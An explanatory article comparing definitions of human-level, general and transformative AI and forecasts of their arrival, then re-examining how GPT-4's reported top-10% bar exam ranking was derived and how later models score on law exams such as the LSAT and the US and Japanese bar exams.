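# Human-level performance as a threshold for transformative AI, and what passing the bar exam shows about it

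## What would count as human-level AI, and what as transformative AI?

Human-level AI is AI that matches people at some stated set of tasks. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or the industrial revolution did. Writers often treat the two as the same, and the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023 is a useful case for distinguishing them. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, said the model showed "human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks". Its main example was a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for US lawyers, on which OpenAI reported a score around the top 10% of test takers. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* later questioned that ranking. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and further models, but whether human-level exam results are evidence of transformative AI is still a question for any model that does well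 on an exam.

GPT-4 is a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. That text, called its training data, came from the public internet and from material that OpenAI had licensed. OpenAI then trained the model further, using people's feedback on its answers, to respond to questions the way users want. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models with one another or with people. Researchers write some benchmarks for machines and also use exams written for people, such as the bar exam.

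"Human-level performance" can mean at least three things. It may mean that the model scored as well as people on certain tests. It may mean that the model is as able as people across mental work generally, including work that exams don't test, such as teaching, negotiating and running a research project. Or it may mean that machines can now do whatever people do, including manual work. OpenAI claimed only the first. In the same sentence of its announcement, it acknowledged that GPT-4 is "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios", and *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) limits the claim to a majority of the exams that OpenAI tried. How far the scores support a broader claim depends on which tasks "human-level" covers and which people the model is compared with, and published definitions differ on both.

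### Definitions that start from the impact

Later writers on transformative AI usually start from a definition by Holden Karnofsky, then at the Open Philanthropy Project, a US grant-maker. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it as AI that causes a change in society at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition doesn't require AI to match human performance, have consciousness or emotions, or reach a particular test score.

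Since that wording leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, which AI could satisfy in any of several ways. AI systems might be able to do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. They might be able to do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or earned over half of its wages, for roughly what it costs to employ people. Or some technology built on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might itself be the main driver of the change. The second route involves physical work most clearly, because most of the world's full-time jobs would have to include a lot of manual labour, although the work that earns half of the world's wages could in principle include more desk work.

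Karnofsky notes that neither human-level AI nor transformative AI strictly implies the other. He expected that AI with general human ability would probably be transformative, but allowed that AI lacking many human abilities could be too. The distinction matters for measuring progress. People can at least try to check whether AI can do most jobs at human cost, but historians would have to judge, some time afterwards, whether it has set off a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

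The word "transformative" also circulates in far weaker senses. Consultancies and government offices were writing in 2018 that AI was already transforming finance, business and American life. Open Philanthropy published a short note just to stress how extreme a change it had in mind. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to tidy this up by separating three levels. All of them require change that is practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. The levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is:

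- Narrowly transformative AI has the potential to change one domain for good, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- Transformative AI, in their middle sense, could reach most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A pervasive rise in productivity would be one sign of it.
- Radically transformative AI could also bend the measures of human progress themselves, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

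Karnofsky's threshold is the radical one. AI that changed this century as much as electricity changed the last would be enormously important but would not meet it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone caution that no single technology has clearly produced the scale of change Karnofsky requires on its own, and that scholars disagree about how much of the industrial revolution to credit to the steam engine. They think AI may be an exception because it is more a method for producing a cluster of technologies than a single technology.

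### Definitions that start from ability

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. Most definitions of AGI specify what the machine must be able to do, but not what consequences it must have. The best-known is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (as quoted in *AGI*, an overview by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems). Measuring AI against paid work makes sense if the concern is jobs, but it is unclear which humans are meant and whether "most" refers to a share of tasks, jobs or wages.

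*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, replaced the single threshold with a grid. One axis is generality, the range of tasks a system can handle. The other is performance, expressed in percentiles (the share of a reference group that scores lower). An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To earn one of these grades as an AGI, a system must reach it on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. A program that reaches it on only one clearly scoped task, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, earns the "narrow" version of the grade.

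Under that arrangement, a bar score above the median of trained candidates could at most support a claim to competence at one narrow task. Even that claim needs care, because Morris and colleagues want benchmarks made of tasks people value in the real world and warn against choosing measures because they are easy to score.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach, based on psychology. It defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its mental abilities. The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognition, which psychologists developed over a century by studying which test results tend to rise and fall together. It has ten domains, each worth 10% of a total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term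 memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. A system that scored 100% would be an AGI (GPT-5 reached 57%). Because no domain can add more than 10%, excelling in one cannot make up for lacking another.

Hendrycks and colleagues say their target is human-level AI, not "economy-level AI". Their tests cover what well-educated people commonly know and can do, and exclude specialised professional expertise. A system therefore gets no direct credit for knowing legal doctrine, although the reading, writing and reasoning that a bar exam demands overlap with two of the ten domains.

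The broadest definitions are two used by AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defines "high-level machine intelligence" as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" is achieved when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 2023 survey told participants to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. Both definitions include physical work, since "every task" makes no exception for it and the occupations participants were asked about in 2023 included truck drivers and surgeons.

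Definitions of human-level AI differ in which humans they use for comparison almost as much as in which tasks they include. AISafety.info, an introductory reference on AI risk, describes human-level AI as able to solve most of the cognitive problems that an average human can solve. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as the standard, Morris and colleagues use adults who already have the skill in question, and METR uses experts. The average adult and the well-educated one may have similar general knowledge, but without legal training both would presumably do far worse than a law graduate on a bar exam, and the average adult would presumably fail. Calling an AI "human-level at the bar exam" is therefore meaningless without specifying which humans it is compared with.

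### How AGI lost its physical tasks

Early descriptions of generally intelligent machines included physical abilities. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* recounts that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would soon read Shakespeare, play office politics, grease a car and have a fight. The term AGI first appeared in a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, who wanted systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Those operations involve a lot of physical work, though Gubrud could be read as asking only for systems that do the planning. The "coffee test", usually credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, more clearly requires physical ability, because the machine has to enter a stranger's home and make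 a pot of coffee.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI dropped physical abilities once it became obvious that handling objects would stay difficult for machines. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Machines can do difficult mathematics, yet most robots struggle to fold laundry or twist a doorknob. This is Moravec's paradox, an observation from 1988 that what is easy for people is hard for machines, and often the reverse.

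Definitions of AGI seem to have varied over time in whether they include physical tasks, rather than steadily dropping them. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term among computer scientists from 2001, already described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. Two decades later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus still included cooking in an arbitrary kitchen among five tests for AGI. *A Definition of AGI*, which Marcus co-authored in 2025, leaves out motor skills and touch. OpenAI's charter is less clear. It refers to economically valuable work, much of which is manual, but Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI means to include manual work, noting that the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

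There are decent reasons for leaving physical tasks out. Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind, not the quality of the motors and sensors attached to it. Morris and colleagues observe that physical abilities lag behind other abilities, and they hold that physical abilities make a system more general but aren't required for AGI. They also allow that some routes to AGI may require a body in practice, because a machine may need one to acquire the knowledge of the world that some cognitive tasks depend on.

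The narrower definition can mislead people. Someone who hears that a company has reached AGI may reasonably picture machines that can replace a nurse, an electrician or a cook. METR's working definition is AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, so the claim could be true under that definition even if machines still couldn't do most of what those three people do.

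Some definitions of AGI have come to depend on economic effects, as definitions of transformative AI do. METR lists one that equates AGI with 100 billion dollars in profits and another that equates it with 10% growth in world GDP. An exam score has no bearing on whether either has been met.

### What the forecasts are forecasts of

Dates for the arrival of human-level AI inherit all of this. The AI Impacts surveys give the cleanest demonstration, because they put both of the group's definitions to researchers from the same field. On paper the two describe nearly the same event. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should already have every occupation covered. The forecasts look quite different:

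| Survey taken in | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates for tasks and the 2024 date for occupations come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the newest round. The earlier dates for occupations come from the survey reports, with the 2016 date calculated from a forecast of 122 years. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks moved slightly earlier while the date for occupations moved a quarter of a century later, so whether AI seemed to be getting closer depended on which series was quoted.

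The people who ran the newest survey wrote that the reason for the gap is unclear, though differences in definition and phrasing may contribute. The order of questions in the 2023 survey is another possible reason. Before answering about full automation, participants had to say when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may well answer more cautiously than someone who has been thinking about "tasks" in the abstract. This is a guess, but it would fit with people tending to forget manual work until somebody mentions it.

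The 2024 figures have other limitations. AI Impacts collected them in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so they predate every model released since the start of 2025. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading venues. About 10% replied, and the analysis used 1,580 responses. Portfolio adds that the sample probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues.

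The term "high-level machine intelligence" has been given two definitions. Before AI Impacts ran its first survey, other researchers had used it for AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That is a much lower bar than the AI Impacts definition, which requires AI to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, correctly cites the gap of about 69 years as evidence of how strongly framing affects the answers, but it mistakenly attaches the older, easier definition to the AI Impacts result.

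More recent forecasts use a definition that excludes physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance that it happens by 2039. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

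These dates are later than the AI Impacts survey's 2042, which seems odd because the Institute's definition is easier to meet in most respects and its panel answered more than a year later, after a period of fast progress. The definition excludes physical work, lets AI fall short on a tenth of the tasks and allows up to five times the cost. It is plainly stricter only in the human standard it sets. Different respondents and a differently constructed question may explain the reversal. Dates from separate surveys shouldn't be read as a single timetable in which easier milestones come first.

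The same panel also forecast AI's impact on a scale of historical importance, where electricity is level 8, "the technology of the century", agriculture is level 9, and the rise of humans is level 10. On average, the experts gave AI a 24% chance of being at level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of being at level 10. Together, that is a 35% chance of something near Karnofsky's threshold by 2040, compared with a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, even assuming AGI comes this century. The two sets of figures are different kinds of averages and can't be compared precisely, but they suggest that a fair number of these experts don't think AGI is necessary for change on a historic scale.

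The public also draws distinctions of this sort. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by the AI company Anthropic in October, found that 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while only 5% of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Among Anthropic's staff, the figures were 91% and over half. Someone can consistently expect the discovery but not the replacement, because making one brilliant discovery is a different task from doing a full week's work.

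### The definitions side by side

A bar exam gives candidates a sample of mental tasks under a time limit and ranks their results against each other. The table's last column gives the most a good score could contribute under each definition.

| Definition | Mental tasks | Physical tasks | Human standard | Could an exam result satisfy any part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI (Karnofsky) | Whatever the impact requires | Whatever the impact requires | None in the main definition | No |
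| Radically transformative AI (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone) | Whatever the impact requires | Whatever the impact requires | None | No |
| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | Most economically valuable work | Unclear | "Humans", unspecified | No, an exam is not paid work |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | Not required | Median of adults who have the skill | Yes, for one narrow task |
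| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Ten cognitive domains | Left out | Well-educated adult | Indirectly, through reading, writing and reasoning |
| High-level machine intelligence (AI Impacts) | Every task | Included | Human workers | At most one task among all |
| Full automation of labor (AI Impacts) | Every occupation | Included | Human workers | No |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | 90% of useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Left out | 90th-percentile professional | No, the tasks are those of the job |

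## How well did GPT-4 do on the bar exam?

OpenAI said that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of bar exam takers. The evidence for the score itself is fairly good, at least for the multiple-choice half of the exam, but the evidence for the ranking is much weaker because the ranking depends heavily on which test takers GPT-4 is compared with.

### How the exam works

When OpenAI released GPT-4, most US states used the Uniform Bar Exam (UBE), written by the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), to license lawyers. The exam takes twelve hours over two days. Candidates typically have a four-year degree, three years of law school and weeks or months of exam preparation, and about one in five still fail on their first attempt.

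| Part | What candidates do | Time | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Bar Examination (MBE) | Answer 200 multiple-choice questions | 6 hours | 200 |
| Multistate Essay Examination (MEE) | Write six essays | 3 hours | 120 |
| Multistate Performance Test (MPT) | Complete two practical drafting tasks | 3 hours | 80 |

Most MBE questions describe a short scenario, including details that may not matter. In one sample question, a train has hit a man's car at a crossing, and a woman who lives nearby but didn't see the accident offers to testify that the train always sounds its whistle. The candidate has to decide whether a court may hear her (it may, because a company's routine practice counts as evidence). The essays require candidates to recall the law and apply it to a set of facts. For the MPT, candidates draft something a new lawyer might have to write, such as a memo. They work from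 a file of facts and a small library of legal materials, so they don't need to recall any law.

The three parts count for 50%, 30% and 20% of a total out of 400. NCBE scores the MBE and adjusts the results so that scores from different sittings are comparable. Answering around 60% of the questions correctly gives a score of about 133 out of 200. States grade the written parts, and NCBE then scales those grades to the MBE, according to The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)*. Scaling gives the written half roughly the same average and spread as the multiple-choice half, so a candidate's written score depends partly on how their answers compare with other candidates'.

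Each state sets its own pass mark. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) lists marks from 260 in Alabama and Minnesota to 273 in Arizona, with 270 the most common. The individual parts generally have no minimum score, so a candidate can make up for weak essays with good multiple-choice answers.

The National Conference of Bar Examiners doesn't publish percentiles for the Uniform Bar Exam. It and the states release average scores and pass rates, since a licensing board only needs to know who passed, so anyone who wants a score's percentile has to estimate it from other data.

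### The experiment behind the claim

GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5, had failed the multiple-choice part of the exam, the only part Bommarito and Katz (2022) gave it in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*. They ran 107 practice exams, using seven ways of wording the request and a range of technical settings. GPT-3.5 did best when asked to rank its three best answers, and with the best settings it got 50.3% of the questions right. That is twice the rate for guessing, but well below the 68% that NCBE reports as the average for students. Training the model further on 200 practice questions made it worse. Bommarito and Katz thought a language model might well pass this part within 18 months, and GPT-4 did so in under three months.

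For the new test, Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito worked with Shang Gao and Pablo Arredondo of Casetext, a legal technology company. Casetext had just launched an AI legal assistant that ran on GPT-4 (LawNext, 2023), so two of the four authors worked for a company that stood to gain from a good result. OpenAI checked whether the exam questions had been in GPT-4's training data and reported that they hadn't. The researchers released their results as part of the GPT-4 launch.

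The multiple-choice questions came from a full-length practice exam that NCBE sells, which uses questions from past exams. The team told GPT-4 to answer as if it were taking the bar exam and to rank its top three choices. In half of the sessions, they also told it to justify its answer and cite legal authority. They tried three settings of "temperature", which controls how random the model's word choices are, and ran each combination of prompt and temperature three times, for a total of 18 sessions.

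GPT-4 averaged 75.7%, compared with 49.2% for ChatGPT, the chatbot version of GPT-3.5. GPT-4 got 88% of contracts questions right but only 61% of civil procedure questions, and it scored below the student average in constitutional law and torts (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence). In about 15% of its attempts at torts questions, the correct answer was not among its top three choices.

For the written half, Katz and colleagues used the six essay questions and two drafting tasks from the July 2022 exam. Each essay question has several sub-questions, which human candidates see together. The team gave these sub-questions to the models one at a time, lightly reworded as complete sentences, because the models wrote more detailed answers that way. They split up the drafting tasks the same way. This may have helped GPT-4.

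Two of the paper's authors, a law professor and a practising attorney, then graded the answers together, comparing them with "representative good answers", which are real candidates' answers that state bars publish as examples. They gave GPT-4 an average of 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the drafting tasks, where four or higher generally counts as a pass. Its worst answers contained serious errors. For instance, it miscalculated how to divide the assets of an invalid trust and mishandled the rule against perpetuities, a part of property law that many students also struggle with.

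GPT-4 scored 297 in total: 157 on the MBE, 84 on the essays and 56 on the drafting tasks. ChatGPT scored 213. GPT-4's written points match a proportional conversion, since 4.2 out of 6 is 70%, and 70% of the 200 points available is 140. In a real sitting, NCBE would have scaled the written grades against those of the other candidates, so a 4.2 could have been worth more or less than 140 points. OpenAI reported a total of 298 for GPT-4, with one more point on the MBE.

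### Which candidates GPT-4 outscored

Katz and colleagues mentioned the percentile only in a footnote to the draft they released alongside GPT-4, where they described the score as "approaching the 90th percentile". OpenAI put the ranking in the first paragraph of its announcement. Karen Sloan wrote for Reuters that AI could now outperform most law school graduates on the bar exam.

Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to trace the source of the ranking in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, which he posted in May 2023 and published in a journal in March 2024. He notes that OpenAI's technical report gives sources for its other exam percentiles but none for the UBE. The best match he found was a chart for the February 2019 Illinois bar exam, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) also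 identifies that sitting as the benchmark the original researchers used. Illinois hadn't yet adopted the UBE, but its exam was similar enough for candidates to use the chart as a rough guide.

February candidates are a poor comparison group because many of them are retaking the exam. Most law students graduate in the spring and take the exam in July, and many of those who fail try again in February. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 people who sat the exam in Illinois had taken it before. Repeat candidates do much worse than first-time candidates. In Illinois in February 2023, 35% of repeat candidates passed, compared with 62% of first-time candidates. On the 2019 chart, 58% of February candidates scored below 270, the usual pass mark. GPT-4 therefore beat 90% of a group in which most people scored too low to pass in most UBE states.

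Martínez uses the Illinois chart for July 2018 to put GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile. Even in July, around 23% of candidates nationally are repeating the exam, so he also estimates GPT-4's rank among first-timers alone and among first-timers who passed.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
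| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's written answers come out below the median in every group except February's, so it owes its overall rank to the multiple-choice questions.

### Working out the percentile

The last two rows of the table are estimates, because nobody publishes the full distribution of first-timers' scores. Martínez assumed the scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, so he needed only their average and standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average.

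NCBE reports that first-timers average 143.8 on the MBE. Because it scales the written half to match, Martínez used the same average there, which makes the average total 287.6. He then worked out the standard deviation from New York's pass rate. If x is the pass mark, μ the average, and z the point on a standard bell curve below which the failing share of candidates falls, then:

standard deviation = (x − μ) / z

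The percentiles in his paper imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. With New York's pass mark of 266, that corresponds to about 27% of first-timers failing. GPT-4's score of 298 is then only slightly above average:

(298 − 287.6) / 35 ≈ 0.30 standard deviations

On a bell curve, about 62 of every 100 first-timers fall below GPT-4's score. The pass mark of 270 is about half a standard deviation below the average, so about 31 of the 100 fail, and GPT-4 outscored all of them. Among the 69 who pass, it outscored 31 (62 minus the 31 who fail), or 45%.

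The same calculation applies to the written half, where the average is 143.8 and the standard deviation is about 18. GPT-4's 140 is a fifth of a standard deviation below average, ahead of 42 in 100 first-timers. Martínez set the cut-off for this half at 135, half of 270. About 31 of the 100 score below that, so GPT-4 is ahead of between 10 and 11 of the remaining 69, or about 15%. The percentage drops so much because GPT-4 is only five points above the cut-off, and few of the remaining 69 score between 135 and 140.

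The paper's abstract puts GPT-4 at about the 48th percentile overall among people who passed, but its results section puts it at about the 45th. The calculation supports the 45th for a score of 298. The paper's conversion table lists the 48th percentile for a score of 300, so the abstract may rely on a rounded score. The abstract's figure may also be left over from an earlier version of the analysis, in which Martínez estimated the standard deviation differently.

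Some of the assumptions are rough, since Martínez combines a national average with New York's pass rate, and first-timers there may not be typical. But the error this could cause is limited. If the standard deviation were 30 instead of 35, GPT-4 would rank at about the 64th percentile of first-timers and the 49th of those who passed. If it were 40, GPT-4 would rank at about the 60th and 41st percentiles. Under the original estimate, a candidate would need about 332 points to reach the 90th percentile of first-timers, 34 more than GPT-4 scored.

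The 15th percentile for writing should be treated with more caution. To calculate it, Martínez assumed that everyone who scored below 135 on the written half failed the whole exam, although some of them will have passed because of their multiple-choice scores. He concedes that the assumption is implausible, but expects the errors for the two halves to balance out. Counting those people among the passers would probably raise GPT-4's percentile for writing somewhat.

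The right comparison depends on the claim. OpenAI referred to "test takers", so the fairest comparison is with July candidates or first-timers, and GPT-4 did better than most of them. If the claim is taken to be about lawyers, the better comparison is with people who passed, though they are newly qualified rather than experienced. Whether GPT-4 meets the standard that Morris and colleagues call "Competent", the median of adults who have the skill, also depends on the comparison group. On this one exam, GPT-4 is above the median if the skilled adults are law graduates taking it for the first time, and slightly below it if they are the graduates who pass.

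### Whether the score itself holds up

All of these percentiles depend on the score of 298 being correct. Martínez checked the multiple-choice half by repeating the experiment with official NCBE questions. He added two temperature settings and ran each combination of settings five times, for 50 sessions. GPT-4 got 75.6% right, almost the same as the original 75.7%. Neither temperature nor asking for explanations made a significant difference, and averages for the ten combinations ranged from 75.0% to 76.6%.

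Larger changes to the instructions did affect GPT-4's score. In one condition, Martínez wrote only "Please answer the following question" before each question. In the other, he used the best settings from the replication and added several sample questions with worked answers. GPT-4 scored 70.9% with the bare instructions and 79.5% with the examples. Those results scale to about 150 and 164 points, which are the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-timers. With the written score left at 140, the total would range from 290 to 304. Even 304 is only around the 68th percentile of first-timers, still below the claimed top 10%.

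The written score is much less secure. States that use the UBE have to train their graders and calibrate them to common standards, according to The Bar Examiner's *What Is the UBE?*, and Martínez identifies three ways in which Katz and colleagues departed from normal practice:

- They reported no official rubric. NCBE gives graders guidelines for awarding grades and a detailed sheet of the points that each answer should cover. Katz and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with Maryland's representative good answers, which the state describes as neither average passes nor necessarily perfect. Nobody outside the Maryland board knows what scores they received, so it is hard to say what score an equally good answer deserves.
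- The two graders were legal experts but reported no training in grading bar exams.
- They knew they were grading a machine. Official graders start by marking 30 practice essays blind, to make sure that they apply the same standard. Katz and colleagues did send selected answers, without identifying the writer, to other lawyers, whose grades matched or exceeded their own. Those lawyers presumably had no rubric or special training either.

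These faults don't show that the grades were too high. Katz and colleagues say they graded conservatively, and acknowledge that they couldn't reproduce NCBE's process. But Martínez is also suspicious because GPT-4 did much worse on other exams that involve writing. OpenAI reported that it scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on an English literature exam for advanced high-school students, and around the 54th on the writing section of the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school.

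A small grading error would change GPT-4's ranking. Martínez calculates that if the written score were nine points too high, correcting it would move GPT-4's writing from the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates to the 24th. Its total score would then be 289, about average for a first-time candidate.

### The original authors' reply

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by the 90th percentile estimate and considered it conservative. They said they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and had compared the model with candidates from before the Covid-19 pandemic, when, according to anecdotal evidence, law students were learning more.

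Neither reason answers the objection about February. Both Illinois charts predate the pandemic, so the pandemic can't explain why the same score ranks about 22 percentile points lower in July. Cautious essay grading may mean that GPT-4 deserved a higher score, but it doesn't change who else was taking the exam. Both sides agree that converting the score into a percentile is difficult without official distributions.

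Katz and Bommarito also promised to correct "points of confusion and misunderstanding" in the final version of their paper, which came out in April 2024. The abstract reports that GPT-4 scored about 297, well above every UBE state's pass mark, but gives no percentile. OpenAI declined to comment on Martínez's findings when Tech Brew (2024) asked that month. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a study of training other language models to answer MBE questions, cites Martínez's estimates of the 68th and 45th percentiles as corrections to the original figure.

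Martínez doesn't dispute that GPT-4 passed, and only a large error would change that result. GPT-4 scored 158 on the MBE, so it needed 112 on the written half to reach 270, and only about 4% of first-time takers score below 112. The margin looks thinner in the grades themselves. By the conversion Katz and colleagues seem to have used, GPT-4 needed an average grade of 3.4 out of 6, and they gave it 4.2. For GPT-4 to have deserved to fail, they would have had to overmark its answers by about 0.8 points on average, which is possible but unlikely, since the outside lawyers were no harsher.

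GPT-4 also improved on GPT-3.5 in the re-analysis. Martínez places GPT-3.5 at around the 2nd percentile of first-timers, about 60 percentile points below GPT-4. OpenAI had claimed a gain of about 80 points, from the 10th percentile to the 90th.

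## What do current models score on professional exams, and could they have memorised the answers?

Models released since GPT-4 have come close to full marks on some multiple-choice legal exams. Lawyers and law professors have given their written answers much lower marks, but most of those tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so they are a weak guide to how well the newest models write. A model could also score highly because the exam questions were in its training data. GPT-4 had clearly memorised some coding problems, but the evidence suggests that memorisation explains little of the best recent multiple-choice results.

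### Multiple-choice scores

US law schools use the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) to select students. It tests reasoning and reading and requires no legal knowledge, so a model could score well without knowing the law. The top score is 180. GPT-4 scored 163, around the 88th percentile, and the median score among students admitted to Harvard Law School is 174.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), a paper listed for the ICML machine-learning conference, reports the first perfect score by a language model on an officially disclosed LSAT. Ku gave the 77-question test from April 2025 to eight reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got every question right when Ku simply asked for the answer. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 each missed one, which still converts to the maximum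 score of 180.

Luck played some part in the perfect score. Kimi K2 Thinking got 76 questions right when Ku told it to act as an expert LSAT instructor and work through a set method, and 74 when Ku told it to reply with a single letter. DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern, missing one question with the plain request and none with the other two. Several models now miss between zero and three questions on this test, which is probably a fairer summary than saying that one of them has mastered it.

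Ku then changed one thing at a time to find out what the scores depended on. For the strong models, the wording of the request and the order of the answer options made almost no difference. Taking the most common of five answers also helped little, because the models usually gave the same wrong answer all five times. Switching off the reasoning phase, which Ku could do only for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, had a clearer effect. On the April 2025 test, GPT-5 fell from 98.7% to 93.5% and Claude Opus 4 from 98.7% to 90.9%. On 1,037 questions from ten older tests, they fell by 3.4 and 2.5 points respectively, with most of the loss in logical reasoning. Two small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning wrote out steps in the same format but still scored below 64%, so writing text that looks like reasoning isn't enough to score well.

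The most recent figures for the US bar exam come from *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026), a press release from Descrybe, which sells one of the systems tested. On a 200-question practice exam from the National Conference of Bar Examiners, ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored between 88.5% and 93.5%, compared with about 76% for GPT-4 on a similar practice exam. Descrybe's own system answered all 200 questions correctly. Because Descrybe also designed the test, both its own score and its rivals' scores need independent confirmation, though it had no obvious reason to inflate its rivals' scores. In 49 of their 52 wrong answers, the three rival models gave confident, well-organised reasoning.

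Scores have risen most sharply on Japan's bar exam. A question in its multiple-choice section may set out five statements of law and ask which combination is correct, so misjudging one statement can lose all the marks. *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (Shin, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67 out of 175 on the 2024 exam, where the pass mark was 93. After Shin trained it on earlier papers and had it check its own answers, it averaged 94.7. In October 2026, *XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 173 on the same exam. On the 2026 exam it scored 171, where the pass mark was 99 and human candidates averaged 118.

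Some of the gap between 67 and 173 probably comes from the testing method. Shin told GPT-4.1 to output only the answer, which stopped it from working through the statements first. Opus 5.5 may also have had relevant statutes to consult, since Shin marks one of the model's other results as obtained without such help but leaves the exam scores unmarked. Looking up the law added 17 to 25 points for the much smaller model that the October paper is about.

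That smaller model, XLaw-JP-27B, runs on a single graphics processor and scored 130 on the 2026 exam, slightly above the average of 126 for candidates who passed. Shin's company offers it to the public, so this result also comes from an interested party, although anyone can download the model and check. Exam ability can also be quite uneven. The same model answered only 62 of 120 questions correctly on Japan's patent attorney exam, where about 78 is a pass, and it did barely better than guessing on the patent questions themselves.

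Tests on other exams, mostly of older models, show similar weak spots. *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations* (2025) reports results for thirteen models on patent attorney papers. OpenAI's o1 scored highest in most years, averaging 82%. Accuracy fell by about a third on questions that involved conditions, dates or several sources of information.

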